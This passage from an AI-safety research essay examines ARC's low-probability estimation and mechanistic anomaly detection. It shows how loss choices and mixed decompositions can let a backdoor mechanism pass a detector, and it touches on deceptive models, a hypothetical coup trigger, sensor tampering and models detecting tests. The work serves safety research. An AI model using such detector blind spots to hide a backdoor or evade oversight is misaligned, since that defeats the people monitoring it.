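to the KL divergence. If $q$ is $10^{-9}$, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is a thousand times too low, but the KL divergence rises by only $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Now take a harmless feature that is active on half of all inputs, and suppose the fitted model puts the figure at 51%. This adds $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, about 34 times as much. An algorithm with room to correct only one of these errors will correct the harmless one. That would be acceptable for MAD, which can leave rare mechanisms out of π, but it would ruin LPE.

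The factor $p$ in front of the bracket causes the problem. Without it, the penalty would depend only on the ratio of $q$ to $p$, much like the loss Wu and Hilton used to score estimates for rare tokens. But then every rare feature would matter as much as a common one, and a large network may have millions of rare features that have nothing to do with catastrophes. The loss should favour features that affect the catastrophe detector $C$, but the algorithm may not be able to identify them until it has explained the network. ARC considers defining such a loss a major open question for this approach.

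Surprise accounting has a similar weakness when the evidence consists of safe outputs. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, and a test of a million inputs finds none. An explanation that gives the correct chance leaves about 0.14 bits of surprise, while one that puts the chance at $10^{-12}$ leaves almost none. The more accurate explanation therefore scores slightly worse, even before we add the bits needed to describe the danger.

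Hilton has suggested first finding the best explanation of the model's average loss, then "fine-tuning" it with an objective that concentrates on the relevant tails. He added that, for events too rare to sample, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

### When a guess of zero beats sampling

The matching sampling principle measures accuracy by squared error. For an event of probability $p$, the average of $m$ random runs has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/m$, which is about $p/m$ when $p$ is small. Always guessing 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, so it beats sampling whenever $p$ is below about $1/m$. If $p = 10^{-9}$ and $m = 10^6$, then

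$$p^2 = 10^{-18}, \qquad \frac{p}{m} = 10^{-15}.$$

Guessing 0 gives a thousand times less error than sampling, although the guess uses no information about the network. A sample of a million runs includes the event only about one time in a thousand, and the estimate is then at least $10^{-6}$, which is a thousand times too high. The rest of the time, sampling also returns 0.

An estimator could therefore match sampling by returning 0 for every catastrophe rarer than $1/m$. The random contexts in ARC's version of the principle stop π from simply containing the answer, but the estimator could still return 0, because 0 is a good guess in every context where catastrophes are rare. The principle also applies to larger numbers of runs. With $10^{11}$ runs, sampling would estimate $p$ to within about 10%, and a matching estimator would have to do about as well. But it could take as long as the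 $10^{11}$ runs, so the principle doesn't guarantee that it would be faster than sampling.

The Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used has a different problem. It is infinite for an estimate of 0, which ordinary sampling can return, so sampling has an infinite expected loss and any positive constant beats it. Under either measure, LPE needs a stronger baseline than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling would be better wherever it can find the event.

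ARC hopes to do far better on trained networks than the principle guarantees, because trained networks have a lot of structure. One of ARC's examples is like the detector with three independent conditions, but has 20 conditions that each hold one time in a hundred, so the product of their probabilities is $10^{-40}$. About 10,000 runs would measure each condition's frequency to within roughly 10%. If the conditions are independent, the product of the measured frequencies would typically be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true probability.

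Squared error can't be used to test this hope, because a guess of 0 would have an error of only $10^{-80}$ here. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes an even bolder conjecture, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on all problems. OpenAI's model found a counterexample to a related conjecture, which is evidence against at least some versions of this one.

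### One total, two mechanisms

One of Christiano's tests for anomaly detection uses a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. ARC wants a method that can tell which statement the model believes. Suppose the question is whether it is raining or the road is closed. In the trusted set, the model says yes in 90% of cases, in 89.99% because it believes it is raining and in 0.01% because it believes the road is closed.

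One explanation lists the two beliefs separately, and a merged explanation specifies only that the model believes at least one of the statements in 90% of cases. Both give the exact total. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the separate explanation lets the procedure drop the closed road and flag any answer that depends on it. The merged explanation has no part to drop, so the same answer passes. Surprise accounting could favour the merged explanation if it predicts the answers equally well and takes fewer bits to state.

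Testing an explanation in many contexts only partly solves the problem. A merged explanation becomes inaccurate when the balance between rain and closed roads changes, so requiring accuracy across contexts favors explanations that separate common mechanisms. But ignoring a mechanism with a probability of 0.0001 adds a squared error of only $10^{-8}$. The average of 10,000 random runs has an expected squared error of about $9 \times 10^{-6}$, so an estimator that only has to match that accuracy can ignore closed roads.

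Separate terms are no help if each one mixes the mechanisms. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set. An ordinary mechanism produces $u$, a backdoor produces $v$, and the output is

$$f = 99u + v = 50(u+v) + 49(u-v).$$

Both expressions have two uncorrelated terms whose variances add up to 9,802. In $99u + v$, the backdoor contributes about 0.01% of the variance, so the ε procedure can drop it. In the mixed expression, the terms contribute 51% and 49%, so the procedure has to keep both.

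Suppose a new input gives $u = 0$ and $v = 99$. The output is 99, an unremarkable value, but it comes entirely from the backdoor. With $99u + v$, the procedure drops $v$, so it accounts for none of the output and flags the input. With the mixed terms, which are 4,950 and $-4,851$, it accounts for the whole output, so the input passes.

This difference matters because ARC's estimators often add uncorrelated terms. Winer describes mechanistic analysis as breaking a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A single neuron can't be deceptive, but studying neurons one at a time would still fail because deception depends on how they interact. Winer therefore wants pieces that are simple and independent, as far as a reasoner with limited computing power can tell. Such pieces may be enough for a good estimate, but they needn't correspond to the mechanisms that MAD has to separate.

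### From a use to a criterion

LPE gives a good reason to reject average loss as a criterion, but it is harder to argue that a use justifies a particular replacement.

A use may itself be poorly defined. ARC chose MAD partly to make "explained well enough" concrete, but MAD requires a definition of "anomaly". ARC's well-defined substitute is to determine whether a fast model $U$ agrees with a slow, trusted model $T$. This task doesn't require separable sub-explanations, because any quick way of predicting $T$'s answer from $U$'s activations would solve it. The argument for separability therefore depends on the original version of MAD, which nobody has managed to define.

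A method may also succeed at a use without explaining anything. In one of ARC's toy problems from 2022, a program turns 10,000 bits into an image of lines, circles and squares, and a trained network detects whether there is a square near the centre. When there is one, the program has usually drawn it as a square, but sometimes four separate lines happen to form it. ARC expected that training a classifier to distinguish these cases would work, so the problem tests explanations only if researchers agree not to use that shortcut.

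In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi makes a similar point about exposing sensor tampering by deleting parts of a plan. If the plan is in English, we can delete half the sentences and check whether the predicted camera images still agree. Matolcsi expects fairly crude deletions could still work if the plan is in a notation that only the AI understands. A related idea, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", is to add noise to the AI's activations. Matolcsi considers these experiments very promising but finds their connection to heuristic explanations tenuous.

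Christiano suggested making backdoor detection harder by requiring the defender to commit to an algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. This would expose detectors that work only on particular kinds of backdoor. But a sufficiently general statistical detector could still succeed without explaining the network.

ARC excludes such shortcuts in estimation by requiring the estimate to be mechanistic, but LPE alone doesn't justify a strict version of that rule. In its work on tail risk, ARC was willing to collect "local data" about individual features by experiment and combine the results by presuming independence. Winer's more recent rule forbids generalising from samples even for parts of a network. ARC's main argument for mechanistic estimates in 2025 was that they should be able to beat sampling by exploiting structure. That argument would also support a method that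 samples some parts of the network. The strict rule makes more sense as protection against a model that training has optimised to look good, so the need for robustness justifies it better than the need to estimate rare events does.

Several criteria can also suit the same use. Rough heuristic estimates could be enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one, but so could a proof that the harmless model's chance of a catastrophe is below $10^{-30}$ and the deceptive model's is above $10^{-20}$. ARC prefers heuristic estimates because it considers proofs about large networks unworkable, not because this use rules proofs out.

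For ELK, the criteria depend heavily on the method. The two-sensor method needs separable links but no estimates of rare events. Estimating detectable tampering needs estimates of rare events but not separable links. So a use determines a criterion only once someone has chosen a method, and ARC's methods are still changing.

ARC explains in its 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that it has partly avoided this problem by aiming for a single π that helps with typical questions about the whole model. But whether a model will attempt a coup when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is a very specific question, so LPE may depend on finding the extra advice that ARC allows for such questions.

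### Practical tasks in wider interpretability

Other interpretability researchers have been having a similar argument since late 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems it wants to solve. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes these as tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Google DeepMind recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's chain of thought, and designing new ones only after those fail.

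ARC would agree about the value of testing. But if a simple method worked, Google DeepMind would consider the task solved and see no need for a more complicated method, while ARC would conclude that the task was too easy to be a good test of explanations. ARC also uses the task to define the goal, and Hilton presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability. The disagreement partly reflects different aims. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach a backup plan if they do. A probe's success on a current model is weak evidence that it would still work in that case.

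*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to Google DeepMind, broadly supports the change. It cites work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detects that it is being tested, in which activation steering revealed behaviour that more elaborate methods can miss. But it warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from its original purpose.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and task performance side by side, because they end up pursuing the performance metric instead of understanding. Its example is tools that describe a network's activations in words. These tools can describe reasoning that never took place, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description. An estimator that always returns 0 is an extreme case of the same problem, since it scores well without any understanding,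 but this fault is easy to identify because the task is precise enough for us to calculate the score.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* questions whether researchers should choose uses in advance, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories. This objection also applies to MAD and LPE, and it supports developing a general theory of explanation first. But Newton could test his theory against the orbits of planets without knowing its later uses. ARC's requirement that π help to answer randomly chosen questions about a network is closer to that kind of test than to a safety application.
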